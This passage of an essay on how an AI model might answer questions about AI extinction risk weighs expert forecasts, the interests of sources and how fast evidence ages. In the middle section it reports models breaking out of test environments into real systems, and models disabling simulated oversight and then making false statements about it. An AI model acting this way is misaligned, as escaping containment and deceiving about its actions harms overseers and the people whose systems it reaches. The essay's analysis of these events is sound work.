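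Safety organisations have interests too. The Center for AI Safety, whose *AI Safety Newsletter* led issue 81 with Coxon's resignation, is a charity that exists to reduce this risk and would struggle to raise money if people stopped believing the risk was real.

Reassurance can be just as self-interested, since companies that expect strict rules have a reason to play down the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the estimate of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, as below 0.01%. He argues that today's language models can't lead to human-level intelligence and that engineers will build safe goals into the systems that do. He also runs a start-up based on a rival approach, so he would benefit if investors doubted language models.

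Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made a more developed case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread over decades because organisations change slowly, which would leave time to find and fix problems. They also argue that intelligence doesn't automatically give a system power, and that ordinary safeguards such as audits and limited permissions can keep people in control. The two have built a readership by criticising AI hype, which is a weak reason to doubt them. Anyone can check how fast businesses and governments hand important decisions to AI, and their case becomes much weaker if that happens quickly.

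The assistant's developer is the hardest interested party to deal with, because it chose the training that shapes the answer. A model from Anthropic might repeat the fears of Anthropic's staff, and a model from a company that opposes regulation might dismiss them. The assistant should say that an AI company made it and rely mainly on sources outside that company. The developer could also swap the company names in a set of test questions and check whether the answers change.

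### What has happened and what people predict

Some claims in this debate no longer depend on forecasts. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to PBS. One of the victims was Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

Researchers have also measured worrying behaviour in laboratories. Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled simulated oversight after being told to reach a goal "at all costs", then made false statements about what they had done. That instruction practically invited the models to ignore limits. In most such experiments, the models failed in basic ways or the researchers caught them.

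The incidents and experiments show that models sometimes act against their operators' wishes and that containment can fail. Extinction would require much more, including systems that could keep operating while governments and companies tried to stop them. The question of extinction therefore belongs to the open frontier. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar distinction by classifying Coxon's warning as a "hazard", something that could lead to harm, rather than an "incident". Security specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology think control would probably be lost gradually at first (*Q&A*, 2026).

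### How quickly the evidence ages

Claims about what AI can do go out of date fastest. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, a year-old measurement is too low by a factor of three to eight. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, so an assistant should check newer tests before repeating their conclusion that current systems can't cause a loss of control.

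Even forecasts for the same year can become outdated within weeks. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. A new model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

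Broader opinions change more slowly. The institute asked its panel twice, nine months apart, to place AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale. On average the experts moved up 0.2 levels, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Asking the same people again is a good method, since a new sample could give different answers even if nobody had changed their mind.

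The AI Impacts surveys show both patterns. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, yet their median estimate of the risk of extinction stayed at 5%. Researchers probably used "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I can't dismiss it", though they may have thought the new date made no difference to the risk. An assistant can still cite a survey like this a year later to show that experts are divided, but it should give the survey's date and not treat the percentage as a measurement.

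### Forecasts without a track record

Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support these percentages. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same argument in more detail in 2024. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from tested physics. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no tested theory of it. Forecasters also can't build a track record on such a rare event, because one who always says 1% and one who always says 0.01% will look equally good for a very long time.

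They are right about the numbers, and the argument applies equally to the low ones. The superforecasters' 0.38% has no better foundation than Hubinger's 10%. Their general forecasting record hasn't carried over well to AI so far. In the 2022 tournament they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, although one contest is weak evidence about who is right on extinction.

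An assistant should therefore defer to experts on the parts they can test, such as whether models evade oversight and whether anyone has a reliable method of preventing it. It should present the overall probabilities as opinions and state them accurately. Shendruk, for example, quotes Hubinger's estimate for the next decade correctly but then restates it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which is much more alarming.

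### Which views the criterion admits

No estimate of the risk comes near 90% support, so the strict list is empty. The permissive version, with its 5% threshold, admits a wide range:

| View of the risk | Support | Permissive (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Practically zero | LeCun, many superforecasters | Probably in |
| Real but below 10% | About half of researchers in 2023 | In |
| 10% or more | 38% to 51% of researchers in 2023, depending on the wording | In |
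| Nearly certain | A few named researchers | Unclear |

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the risk at 99.9%. Since the average answer to that question was 16.2%, at most 18% of respondents can have answered 90% or more, and the true share is probably far smaller. His view is prominent enough that an assistant should explain it if a user asks, but a short answer can leave it out.

Since the strict version admits nothing and the permissive version admits nearly everything, the criterion does little to narrow the answer here. It does rule out two common ones, that experts have dismissed the risk and that they agree AI will probably kill everyone. The assistant could say:

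> It's possible, but nobody knows how likely it is, and experts disagree widely. Today's AI systems probably couldn't do it. The main worry is about future systems far more capable than people that pursue goals nobody intended, because researchers don't yet have a reliable way to control them. In a 2023 survey, half of the AI researchers who replied saw at least a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently take away its power. Forecasters with good records on other subjects put the chance of extinction by 2100 below 1%. All these figures are personal judgments. Sceptics expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to fix problems as they appear. In 2026, AI models broke out of tests and into real companies' computers. This shows that safeguards can fail, but not that people couldn't stop a more dangerous system. An AI company made me, so you may want to compare this with the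 International AI Safety Report, which experts from many countries helped to write.

The answer leaves out Hubinger's estimate because it is one person's view and the survey already covers people who agree with him. If the user has seen the estimate in the news, the assistant should confirm that he gave it and add that it refers to future AI. A user who sounds frightened may need a shorter answer, but the assistant should still say that the risk is uncertain, because promising that nothing will happen would misrepresent what experts think.
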